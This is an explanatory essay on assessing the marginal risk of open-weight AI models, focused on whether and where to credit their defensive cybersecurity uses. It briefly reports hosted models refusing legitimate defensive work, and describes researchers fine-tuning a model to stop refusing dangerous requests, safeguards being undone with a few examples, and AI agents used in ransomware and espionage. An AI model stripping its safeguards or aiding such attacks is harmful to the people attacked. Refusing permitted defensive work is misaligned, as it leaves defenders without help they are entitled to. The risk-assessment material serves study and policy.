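# Counting the defensive uses of a released AI model in its marginal risk assessment

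## What marginal risk is, and the dispute over defensive uses

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Nobody can recall them once the developer has published them. People who assess such a release usually consider its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Most of that work focuses on attackers. But a model that helps a criminal find a flaw in software can also help the software's owner find it first, and may help analysts study an intrusion or health officials spot an outbreak. Developers, researchers and officials disagree about whether to include that help in the calculation and how much it is worth.

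### The exchange of July 2026

The disagreement became a public quarrel in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American systems, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). On July 24 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter urging Washington to hold back. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), had 25 initial signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, the security company CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

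The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They added that open models broaden defensive capability because many separate teams can look for and fix vulnerabilities. Three days later, Nvidia went further in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which launched a coalition to build open security tools. The company asked regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Its main example was Hugging Face, whose staff had used an open-weight model that month to investigate a break-in after closed services refused parts of the work.

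Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, replied on July 27. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control, and said his company had never advocated a ban. But he rejected the claim that putting capable models in many hands "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". He thought the reverse was at least as likely, and gave biology as an example. He proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment is whether a model's aims match those its makers intended). He thought these tests should determine whether open models add risk, without anyone assuming the answer beforehand.

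The two texts address slightly different claims. The signatories wrote that defenders need capable models and that open ones broaden defence. They did not claim that defenders gain more than attackers, and both of their statements could be true of a release from which attackers gain far more. Amodei objected to the word "necessarily", which he supplied himself, and his objection allows for releases that favour defenders. The remaining question is empirical and concerns particular models and threats. Some of the tests that might answer it are not planned. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration told leading developers that it would not put open-weight models through the government's voluntary safety tests, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

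Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, whoever makes it, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The company has since acquired Hugging Face, as Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* notes. Replit, a signatory that builds its products on other companies' models, would welcome cheaper ones; its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Nellis reported that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir had already argued in public that open models running in their customers' own data centres would help control costs.

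Anthropic, on the other side of the dispute, earns its revenue from proprietary systems and was preparing to list its shares. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to defend its business model. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this had ever been his goal.

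Google and OpenAI don't fit this pattern well. Both sell mostly closed models, yet both signed the letter over the weekend after its launch. Forlini suspects that OpenAI feared the government would decide which models companies may offer. But neither company joined Nvidia's alliance, as Shivam observed in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. By August 3, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter, listed more than 270 names, and Anthropic's was not among them. Because companies have such mixed interests, whether they signed or refused to sign is poor evidence of what attackers and defenders would do with a model.

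### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

The standard definition of marginal risk for open models predates the dispute. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extent to which these models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or earlier technology such as web search. The paper's 25 co-authors came from universities, non-profit bodies and companies. They wrote in a personal capacity, but several worked at the time for Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face or Mozilla, all of which later signed the July letter.

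By their definition, a model is open if its weights are widely available. The developer need not publish the training data or code and may attach conditions of use, though these are hard to enforce once the weights are released. "Open-source AI" is a stricter term than "open-weight model" because it also requires access to such things as the training data.

Suppose a hardware shop in a small town begins to sell lock picks, which burglars could already order online. The baseline is the town without the shop's picks but with the mail-order ones. Uplift is how much better someone does a task with the new tool than with the best alternative open to them. If a mail-order pick opens a door in six minutes and the shop's pick opens it in five, the shop's uplift to a burglar is the one minute saved, not the whole burglary.

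Suppose that in the year after the picks go on sale, burglars use them in 20 break-ins, 15 of which would have happened anyway with picks from the internet. Those 15 are the baseline, so the shop has added five burglaries. In the same year, some householders buy the picks, try them on their own front doors and replace the locks that give way, which prevents two burglaries. The dispute is over whether the marginal risk is five burglaries, or three once the prevented burglaries are subtracted.

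An analyst would call those two prevented burglaries defensive credit, meaning the reduction in expected harm that comes from defenders using what the shop, or the developer, released. The baseline applies to this figure too. The shop gets credit only for locks that people would otherwise have left untested, not for those that householders would have tested anyway with a pick ordered online. People can easily apply this discount to attackers and forget it for defenders. The signatories of July 2026 did something close to that when they listed what defenders can do with open models but not what the same defenders could do without them.

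### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues turned the definition into a six-step procedure adapted from threat modelling, the computer security practice of writing down who might attack what, and how. They applied it to two kinds of misuse, including automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search other software for exploitable flaws.

1. Threat identification. The analyst names the misuse, describes how someone would carry it out, and says who the attackers are and what resources they have. For vulnerability detection the attackers run from lone hackers through small groups to states.
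2. Existing risk without open models. Attackers start with an advantage here, because they need only one effective flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them. Sophisticated attackers also had automated tools long before language models. Fuzzers, programs that feed other programs malformed input until something breaks, are an old example, and Metasploit, a free kit for staging test break-ins, is another.
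3. Existing defences without open models. Organisations layer their protections so that one unpatched flaw does not expose everything behind it. They can run detection tools on their own systems before an attacker does, and they can pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. With the status quo written down, the analyst looks for what open models add to it. In early 2024 the group knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools of this kind, but it was unclear whether open models powered them. The group also made a comparison with closed models, whose developers can monitor use. Looking for flaws is normal work for a security team, however, so a developer who sees a customer doing it cannot easily tell whether to worry.
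5. Ease of defending against new risks. Defences do not stand still, so the analyst has to anticipate how defenders will respond, with new measures or with changes to old ones. The group's examples were a project that used language models to widen the coverage of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, and Google's use of them in VirusTotal, its malware-detection service, to explain what a suspicious file does.
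6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst states what the conclusion depends on, such as how fast models will improve, how quickly attackers will adapt and whether untried defences will work.

Defensive use of the released model comes in at step five, since step three covers only defences that exist in the absence of open models. In describing step five, the group note that "(open) foundation models may also contribute to such defenses", and the brackets around "open" make the remark true of AI models in general. Neither the OSS-Fuzz work nor VirusTotal, as the group describe them, depended on anybody publishing weights, and Google at least had no need to download a model from someone else. An assessor who counts defences like these in step five will credit a release with protection that defenders would have had without it.

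The placement of defensive uses is odd in a second way. Defenders' use of the model lowers the risk estimate at step five, but the paper covers the benefits of openness (innovation, scientific research, transparency, competition) in a separate part, and the group say their framework has no mechanism for trading those benefits off against the risk.

### The verdict of 2024

The group first checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps. The studies covered spear-phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images made without the subject's consent, and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven were incomplete. The group noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but on its own it does not demonstrate that open models increase the risk. The comparison also helps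 explain the debate, because researchers who had completed different steps were disagreeing about different things.

The group then judged the marginal risk of open models for automated vulnerability detection to be low. Defenders had absorbed earlier waves of automated tools. They also see more of their own systems than an intruder does, which gives them more signals to analyse at machine speed, whether the model they use is open or proprietary.

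Applying the same six steps to altered sexual images led to the opposite conclusion. Open models had made it much easier for people without special skills to produce images of specific individuals, the models ran on a phone or a laptop, and plausible defences seemed hard to find. Having a copy of the image generator does little to help the person depicted. Defensive credit may therefore range from large to almost nothing, depending on the threat.

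The low rating for vulnerability detection depended on two assumptions about defenders, which Kapoor and colleagues stated at step six. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to state-of-the-art detection tools, including tools based on open models, and that defenders would invest in using those tools to update their security practices. They also assumed that the offence-defence balance (how much harm a unit of attacker capability causes compared with how much a unit of defender capability prevents) would not change dramatically as models improved.

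This was a judgement about the models of February 2024, when Llama 2 and Mistral were typical open releases. The group expected the risk to evolve, and it has. Shivam reported that in July 2026 the security company Sysdig documented JadePuffer, which it described as the first known ransomware operation that an autonomous AI agent carried out from beginning to end. Anthropic had earlier disclosed that attackers in a state-linked espionage campaign used its Claude model to find and exploit vulnerabilities. These cases show that AI now does real work for attackers, but not that open weights are to blame, since Claude is a closed model. In the framework, the Claude case raises the existing risk at step two but adds no evidence of marginal risk at step four.

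The assumptions are also dated. Publishing a model gives attackers and defenders the same weights, and anyone who rents computing power can run a version of a leading Chinese model with its safeguards removed, according to Tom's Hardware. Any advantage defenders keep after a release has to come from things the weights do not contain, such as source code, internal logs and the authority to install a patch. The assumption about investment is also doubtful, because a model does not protect a hospital or water utility that never runs it. The offence-defence balance is the point on which Amodei and the signatories disagreed.

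### What an assessor has to do

To update the 2024 judgement for a new model, an assessor has to work in order, because each step determines what the next one has to measure. The assessor first decides whether to count defenders' use of the model and, if so, whether to subtract it from the risk at step five or record it as a benefit elsewhere. The next step is to set a baseline for both attackers and defenders by asking what rival models, paid access or stolen weights would give each of them if the developer held the model back. The assessor then measures uplift against that baseline, separately for software vulnerabilities, threat analysis and the detection of disease outbreaks. Finally, the assessor corrects the defensive figures for defenders who adopt the model late or never, and weighs what remains against the help to attackers.

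## Whether to credit defensive uses, and where in the analysis

In the lock-pick example, an assessor could report the five extra burglaries as the risk and leave out the two that householders prevented. She could subtract the two and report three. Or she could report five and list the two separately as a benefit of the shop.

The same facts can lead to different decisions. If the town tolerates at most four extra burglaries a year, the shop stays open when the assessor subtracts the defensive benefit and closes when the assessor gives no credit. If the assessor lists the benefit separately, the outcome depends on whether the person who reads the list may overrule the limit. AI developers set similar limits, so where an assessor records defensive credit can determine whether a developer publishes a model's weights.

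### Judging attacker capability alone

Giving defensive uses no credit has a practical appeal because, before release, a developer can properly test how much the model would help attackers but cannot yet see whether defenders will use it or install the fixes it suggests. If the expected help never comes, nobody can take the weights back from attackers. Developers who want to publish also have a motive to expect a large benefit to defenders.

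Before publishing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested only what an attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with the weights, experience training models and a computing budget that could reach seven figures in dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Then they trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string.

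They compared the results with three rival open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of dangerous capability. In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one internal test and below it on the others. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek's R1 that could browse the web. In cybersecurity it never beat o3, and on simulated computer networks every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. The group judged the added risk small, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

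Wallace and colleagues did not measure what gpt-oss would do for defenders, and their conclusion did not depend on it. If a model adds almost nothing for attackers, there is almost no added risk for defensive benefits to offset. Testing attacker capability alone therefore works well as a screen, at least for the threats that the tests cover. It is less useful when a model fails the screen, because the assessor then needs to know whether withholding the model would leave people worse off. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged the same gap in their own procedure, which does not consider the benefits lost by keeping a model closed.

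An attacker's capability is also different from the harm that follows. Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and upset the balance between offence and defence. They measured only offence, but one of their results also bears on defence. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. They noted that needing so many attempts would probably deter an intruder who has to stay hidden on a live system, but perhaps not a well-resourced one searching open-source code in private. A system's owner can test it without having to hide. On private systems, a model that needs many attempts may therefore be more useful to the owner than to an intruder, and a score that counts only attackers' uses leaves out this defensive benefit.

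People who prefer to give no credit can reply that they still count the patches, firewalls and security staff that exist without the release, and leave out only help that has not happened yet. This is a good reason to start from zero credit, but a weaker reason to stay there once defenders have used an early version of the model and somebody has recorded what they fixed.

Most company safety policies start by testing whether a model's capabilities cross a threshold. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these policies as nested if-then commitments. If a model crosses a threshold, the company applies safeguards it named in advance, which may include keeping the model from the public. Nearly all the published policies have thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Defensive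 uses don't affect whether a model crosses a threshold, but crediting them could still matter afterwards, when the company chooses who gets access.

In *Beyond the Binary*, written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks "can be effectively mitigated". They also value defence and want governments and companies to invest in society's readiness, but they treat it as something to build alongside a release. Under their standard, the good a model does elsewhere cannot make up for a threat that nobody can mitigate.

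### Subtracting defensive help from the risk

The argument for subtracting defensive uses is that people care about harm, which depends on both attack and defence. If a model helps a company find and fix a flaw, no attacker can use that flaw against the company, even one who has the model. An assessor who leaves out the fix will overestimate the number of break-ins. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for this in the fifth step of their procedure, where the assessor predicts how defences will respond to a release.

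One objection to subtracting the defenders' gain from the attackers' is that the two estimates differ in quality. The attackers' figure may come from months of testing, while the defenders' is usually a forecast, yet the net figure looks as reliable as the measurement. Subtraction also hides who gains and who loses. If burglars enter five homes and two other householders avoid a burglary by changing their locks, the five may reasonably object to an account in which the others' good luck cancels part of their loss.

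Zhang doubts that the help to defenders will be large. He points out that attackers have long had the advantage of needing only one flaw, and that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust fully in the systems attackers are most likely to target. He adds that early polling of experts leaned towards offence gaining more, at least in the short term.

These are reasons to keep the credit small, but they don't show that it should be zero. An assessor can meet most of the objections by printing the gross figure beside the net one, so that a reader can see how much of the result comes from the forecast and whether the release looks acceptable without it. She can also limit the deduction to observed help, for example among partners who had the model early, and use zero as her low estimate.

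### When publishing helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out what the size of the deduction depends on. They wrote after OpenAI held back the full weights of GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019 and called the delay "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker before they tell the public. Critics of the delay also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed them to prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons about software flaws carry over to AI, so they set out the conditions under which publication helps defenders more than attackers.

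They begin by asking whether each side would get the knowledge anyway. Attackers might work it out themselves or learn it from other attackers, in which case publication adds little to the danger. Defenders may also have it already. A defender that is a large technology company with its own AI researchers may be the party most likely to make the discovery independently, and publication then helps it little.

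The next condition is whether people can absorb the knowledge and apply it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone": they can use a publication but could not have produced it themselves. Who is in the zone depends on what the developer publishes. Model weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train a model. These include many criminals, but also a small charity's security volunteer, if she can run the model and understand its output.

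Defenders face more hurdles. Somebody has to work on a solution, an effective solution has to exist, and it has to reach everyone who needs it at a bearable cost. Defenders can usually clear all of these hurdles when the problem is a software flaw. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a method a researcher published in 2003 for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building, across the world.

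Defensive knowledge can also help attackers. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly so that others could learn to detect such text. When they filtered Grover's articles through a detector, the ones that passed were harder to catch unless the detector trained on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering. An assessor who credits a release with better detection should therefore ask whether attackers can also get the detector.

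Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that misuse of AI tends to exploit social habits. They cited criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. A software update cannot stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

AI models now find flaws in software, and software security is the field where Shevlane and Dafoe thought disclosure works best. But releasing such a model is different from publishing a flaw. A researcher who follows the custom gives the software's maker time to prepare a patch before publishing the flaw. A released model lets everyone look for flaws that nobody has reported, so the makers have had no warning of them. Letting selected defenders use the model before the public does would restore some of the warning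 period.

Shevlane and Dafoe also propose a rule that conflicts with the idea of marginal risk. They would exclude the common argument that publication is justified because someone else will soon publish the same thing, and would have researchers ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. Wallace and colleagues similarly worried that a series of open releases could push capabilities to dangerous levels even if each one added little. Whether or not an assessor adopts the rule, she has to treat attackers and defenders the same way. If she ignores other developers' models when she estimates what attackers gain, she must also ignore them when she estimates what defenders gain, and both estimates will rise.

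### Listing defence as a separate benefit

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, reported on AI models with widely available weights. The report's *Public Safety* section, which covers misuse, lists risks and benefits separately. The risks are CBRN weapons and offensive cyber operations. The first benefit is "cyber deterrence and defense", followed by safety research and outside auditing.

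With separate lists, the risk figure stays comparable from one model to the next because nobody has adjusted it with a forecast. The lists can also include benefits that do not reduce harm. NTIA mentions that firms can analyse sensitive data without sending it to another company, and that they can save money by adapting a model to a narrow job. A company that would have found the same software flaw with a paid service saves money and keeps its data private by using an open model, but its software is no safer as a result. These gains do not belong in a risk estimate because they do not change the amount of harm.

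The drawback is that an assessor may finish with a list of risks and a list of benefits but no way to get from them to a decision, a limitation Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged in their own work. Authors also tend to hold benefits to a lower standard of evidence. For example, NTIA's named example of a defensive tool is Security-BERT, which detects cyber threats. It descends from BERT, a 2018 Google model far smaller than the models NTIA was writing about, so it is poor evidence for what publishing those larger models would add. NTIA itself cautions that many developers do their most effective cyber defence research internally.

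Listing risks and benefits separately can still be useful if the person who makes the final decision has to explain how she weighed them. Someone accountable then makes the awkward tradeoff, rather than leaving it hidden in a formula. For this to work, the assessment needs to measure benefits and risks against the same baseline.

Developers do not always apply the baseline to both harmful and defensive uses. The American company Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026. According to MINT Research (2026), the company used the model card (the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and tests) to assess whether Inkling adds dangerous capability beyond what open models already offer. It reported no material uplift for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or loss of control. It discusses defenders separately, in *A Safe Path to Open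 Weights*, where it describes supporting them and releasing models in stages as ways to prepare the world that a model enters.

This has the advantage of keeping defensive credit out of the risk finding. But if the company finds no material uplift in cyberattacks, that also limits the defensive benefit it can claim. Finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the goal is to exploit it or fix it, so a model that gives attackers nothing new probably gives defenders little that is new. There are exceptions. For example, a bank whose rules forbid it to use Chinese models may gain a great deal from an American model that is no better, while criminals, who follow no such rules, gain nothing. A developer who wants credit for that benefit has to show that such banks exist and would use the model.

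### Counting the same patch twice

Suppose the town council receives the assessor's net figure of three burglaries, which already subtracts the two prevented, and a list of benefits that includes the same two. A councillor who weighs the list against the risk subtracts them again and gets one. If they are subtracted a third time, the total falls to minus one and the shop seems to reduce crime.

A patched software flaw can be counted twice in the same way, first by lowering the estimate of successful attacks and then as a benefit under stronger cyber defence. The double counting is harder to see when it is already in the risk estimate. An assessor might estimate future attacks from last year's incidents, which would have been more numerous without last year's patches. If defenders found some of the patched flaws with earlier open models, and she now credits the new model with the same kind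 of work, she counts part of that benefit twice.

Sorting defensive uses by what they achieve avoids most double counting. Prevented harm goes on its own line in the risk estimate and nowhere else. Saved money, privacy and independence from a supplier go into the list of benefits. Faster analysis of a break-in may both prevent damage and save wages, and then the assessor has to put the prevented damage in the risk estimate and the saved wages in the list of benefits.

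*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed framework for open-weight releases. It was written for Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models' weights. It mentions help to defenders in four places, and a developer who followed all four could count the same patches four times. It lists "defensive capabilities" as a benefit of openness. It suggests that an open community's work in spotting threats may allow developers to raise capability thresholds over time. It argues that open releases can strengthen "societal resilience", meaning a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm that AI causes. And it advises developers to weigh the added risk of a release against its added benefit.

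How much defensive uses could change a release decision depends on which passage of Tse and colleagues the developer follows. They write that a model's benefits do not by themselves determine whether to release it, but they give more weight to resilience. In their scheme, a model's exposure to misuse depends on where people deploy it, who might abuse it and what it can do, and the model crosses a threshold when that exposure exceeds what society can absorb. The same capability can therefore be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. So defensive uses could turn a refusal into a release if they make society resilient enough.

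But they assess resilience at the time of release. Only defenders with early access, if any, have used the model by then, so a strict reader would give it almost no credit for its own defensive uses and would instead credit earlier models, whose effects are already part of the world. Tse and colleagues also write that whether open release lowers net risk depends on defenders adapting faster than open models improve and attackers get hold of them. They offer no way to measure these rates and recommend a "holistic judgment".

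The final step of the scheme gives benefits even less room. It sorts models into zones by the risk that remains after safeguards. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips out the safeguards, and the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer limits access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, for models that cross a "red line" in a particular field such as biological threats, the developer suspends the release. None of the zones has an exception for a model that helps defenders.

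The framework cites three references as evidence for the defensive benefit: Nvidia's announcement of its security alliance, Thinking Machines Lab's release policy, and a post by the UK AI Security Institute on how far open models trail the frontier in cyber skills. Two of the three come from companies with an interest in open models. The group's practical example is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, whose weights the company published after vetted security partners had evaluated the model in controlled settings and other users had gained access. Releasing the model in this order gives defenders a chance to produce the missing evidence, but Tse and colleagues do not report how many flaws the partners found or fixed.

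### Credit only against the threat it reduces

Suppose a model helps hospitals repair their software and also helps a novice grow a dangerous virus. An assessor who adds all the effects together may find that the release does more good than harm, even though the software repairs don't protect people from the virus. She could avoid this by counting each defensive use only against the threat it reduces.

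The rule makes sense because defenders' prospects differ between threats. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic, expects attackers to have the greatest advantage in biology. He worries that capable models may help people turn viruses into pandemic weapons quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, as he thinks the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines showed. Shevlane and Dafoe had made a similar point with HIV, which still has no vaccine. Under their conditions, a software patch can receive a large credit and knowledge of how to make a virus may receive very little, so an average of the two would be wrong for both threats.

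NTIA's lists show how easily a reader could make the mistake. None of the three benefits is a defence against biological weapons, so anyone who weighs the whole list of benefits against the whole list of risks is using cyber defence to offset biological risk. Even within cybersecurity the entries don't match well. NTIA thought that the most significant near-term help to attackers might be with phishing and similar deception, but the defensive uses it emphasised were detecting threats and finding flaws in software. Fixing software flaws doesn't stop an employee from typing a password into a fake login page. Kapoor and colleagues complained that researchers tend to lump different cyber threats together, and the rule would forbid that as well.

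The rule is harder to apply to a company that makes DNA to order and checks each order for dangerous sequences. If an open model helps the company fix a flaw that would have let a customer bypass the check, cyber defence has reduced a biological threat. The rule allows credit against the biological threat as long as the assessor follows the path by which harm would occur. Sorting by the model's skill, with everything about software under "cyber", would wrongly exclude it. If the flaw would also have exposed customers' payment details, the assessor divides the credit between the two threats according to the harm prevented in each, rather than crediting the repair in full against both.

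The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI seems to apply a similar rule to the decision itself. The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, and its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to developers of models with "systemic risk", the law's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, signatories must consider at least CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, and must repeat their assessment until the risk is acceptable across all the risks they have identified. The natural reading is that a good result in one category does not make up for a bad one in another.

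The red lines in Tse and colleagues' framework have the same effect, since crossing one is enough to suspend a release. But the framework's concept of resilience might undo that effect. It covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and public education about misinformation, so a developer who gave society a single resilience score could tolerate more biological capability because firewalls had improved. Scoring resilience separately for each red line would solve the problem.

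Critics of the rule can point out that a developer publishes one set of weights, so it can't reliably release the help for hospitals while holding back the help for the novice. If the biological danger is tiny and the cyber benefit enormous, refusing to compare them could leave many people exposed to attacks that the model would have prevented. This is a fair objection to using the rule for the whole decision, but a weaker one to using it for the risk estimates. An assessor can estimate each threat separately, then tell the decision-maker that the release would make hospitals safer from ransomware and the public slightly less safe from a virus. The decision-maker may still accept the trade, but she then has to defend it to the people who bear the biological risk.

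## What each side would have without the release

The help a release gives an attacker or a defender counts only if they would otherwise have gone without it. An assessor therefore has to work out what else each could have used.

A substitute is another route to a comparable capability, such as a rival model, paid access or stolen weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a single-author preprint, treats a substitute as adequate only for a stated capability over a stated period. A model may match another at finding flaws but be much worse at breaking into a network or working out what an intruder did. People also differ in which substitutes they can get. A sophisticated attacker, such as a state agency or a well-funded gang, can often obtain one even if the developer withholds the model. An opportunistic attacker with few resources gains the capability mainly because somebody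 made it public. Defenders vary as widely, from a bank with its own security team to a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program.

### Older open models

Without the release, attackers and defenders could both still use the open-weight models that developers have already published and cannot recall. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen examples and a few minutes' work are enough to undo even training designed to resist tampering. Refusals are therefore a weak barrier for any attacker or defender who knows how to retrain a model.

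SC Media reported in July 2026 that Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, had tested several models on finding one common type of flaw, in which an application fails to check whether a user may see the record they ask for. GLM-5.2, an older open-weight model from Z.AI, scored 39% on a measure that combines how many real flaws a tool finds with how many of its reports are correct. The best result from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was 37%. GLM-5.2 cost about 17 cents per flaw found, roughly an eighth of the cost of the leading closed models. The highest scores came from closed models inside Semgrep's own harness, the software that gives a model tools and directs its work, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 61%.

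Semgrep warned that this was one run on one dataset and one class of flaw. If the result holds more widely, though, a new open model that only matches GLM-5.2 at this task should get almost no credit for it, because defenders could already download GLM-5.2. They might gain more from a better harness than from a new model.

Semgrep co-founder Drew Dennison distinguished detecting a flaw from writing a working exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. He told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos, Anthropic's most capable family of models for cybersecurity, at producing exploits. An open release that matched Mythos at this would give both sides a new capability. Attackers could use the exploits directly, and defenders could use them to prove that a reported flaw was real before spending time on a repair.

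People who cannot run a published model also cannot use it as a substitute. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3. Commey notes that a "downloadable" model is still far from "usable" for people without such equipment. A government agency can buy the chips, and a criminal group may be able to rent them. A small hospital could pay another company to run the model, but would then lose some of the privacy and independence that make open weights attractive.

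### Hosted models and their refusals

For routine defensive work, the obvious substitute for a released model is one that a company hosts and sells access to. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says customers need no special approval to review code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts. A release should get little credit for helping with these tasks, at least among defenders who can afford the hosted service and are allowed to use it.

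Without the release, defenders may lack help with work that looks like an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, and such refusals pushed Hugging Face towards an open model during its July investigation. The restriction often comes from a model's safeguards rather than its abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which the company sells generally with safeguards that block or limit risky work.

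Developers have found a way to give defenders some of the blocked help. Since August 2026, large corporate customers have been able to run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans code the customer owns and lists flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers cannot instruct Mythos directly, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. If this works as intended, it raises the defenders' baseline without changing the attackers'. An assessor should then give an open release less credit for its defensive uses without reducing the estimated risk by the same amount.

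Hosted access can disappear, however. On June 12, 2026, the White House ordered Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from foreign nationals. The company responded by cutting off all users, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported, and later restored access with the government's approval. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model like this. Defenders outside the United States may therefore reasonably place less weight on a hosted substitute, and an assessor can credit an open model, but only in proportion to the chance that they will need it.

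### Who gets into the trusted-access programmes

A trusted-access programme gives vetted defenders a closed model's restricted capabilities. OpenAI announced plans for one in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) and now runs it as Daybreak. Anthropic followed in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. Its named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By June, Anthropic had about 50 partners and was adding about 150 more in over 15 countries.

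In October Anthropic opened a larger program with three tiers, and existing Glasswing members are moving into the most restricted one. A defender's tier determines what help it can get and how soon.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Users per organisation | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
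| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test break-ins, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants for the lowest tier verify their identity, describe their security work and, if they represent an organisation, confirm basic security controls. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks about background checks and company-controlled devices, and asks for evidence of experience. For example, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs at least two testers with offensive security certificates. Anthropic and the US government jointly review Specialized Access applications.

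Anthropic prohibits even approved users, in every tier, from using the models for mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion or election interference. It also warns that its filters may block permitted work by mistake. A firm that does security work for clients needs separate approval for each service it sells. This matters for the baseline of a small clinic or town council, which may have no security staff and rely on such a firm.

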